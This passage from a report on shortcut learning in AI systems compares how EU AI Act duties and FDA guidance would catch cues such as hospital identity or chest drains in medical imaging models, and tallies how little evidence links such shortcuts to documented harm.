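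Counting the entries in an incident database can also exaggerate harm, because some entries don't involve an injured person. For example, OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is about the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, in which every patient was fictitious.

### What would EU and US rules have caught?

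The EU's AI Act imposes several duties relevant to shortcuts in high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and reflective of the setting where the system will operate. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and try to correct them. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the system's instructions must state its accuracy. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias.

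These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a January 2025 draft on AI devices recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, keep test data separate from training data, and report performance for relevant subgroups.

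Whether a regulator notices a shortcut can depend on how the developer reports results. For the pneumonia detector trained at Mount Sinai and the NIH, a developer could truthfully report the inflated AUC for both hospitals combined. A regulator would have noticed the problem from separate results for each hospital, without any test elsewhere. The table compares this case with a model that uses chest drains to detect a collapsed lung.

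| Requirement or recommendation | Hospital as the cue | Chest drain as the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Helps if developers include hospitals like those that will use the model | Does not help, because real patients often have drains |
| Search for bias | Works if developers treat the hospital as a possible cue | Works if someone has recorded the drains |
| Stated accuracy | May be inflated | May be correct on average but too high for untreated patients |
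| Results for subgroups | Reveal the problem if split by hospital | Reveal the problem if split by drain |
| Human oversight | May catch single errors but probably not their cause | May catch a missed case, if the doctor checks the image carefully |

An audit such as G-AUDIT could help find bias, because most datasets record which hospital an image came from. But neither set of rules names cues that developers must test, so much depends on which ones they think of.

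### From laboratory evidence to documented harm

Showing in an experiment that a model uses a cue is much easier than showing that the model worked badly in practice, and tracing an injury to the cue is even harder. The counts below cover the cases described so far and depend somewhat on how one separates related studies.

| Level of evidence | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers demonstrated a shortcut in a laboratory or on recorded data | More than 20 | Chest drains, silence in fake speech, word overlap |
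| A deployed system performed worse in use than expected, and tests point to a shortcut | 1 | The first Epic sepsis model |
| Records trace harm to a particular person back to a learned shortcut | 0 | None |

Even the Epic case is not entirely clear, because predicting sepsis earlier is also harder. Content-moderation services and software that rates job applicants are also real products, but testers used their own examples, so those results belong in the first row. The withdrawn GPT-4o update affected real users, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the cause.

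Two other cases involve serious harm but do not meet the definition of shortcut learning. The Tempe crash was fatal, but nobody has shown that a learned cue contributed to it. The algorithm that selected patients for extra care disadvantaged Black patients because it was trained to predict cost instead of need.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that shortcuts have harmed nobody, because the available records would rarely reveal such harm. If a patient died after a model missed a collapsed lung, investigators would need the original X-ray and the exact version of the model so they could add a chest drain to the image and see whether the model then detected the collapse.
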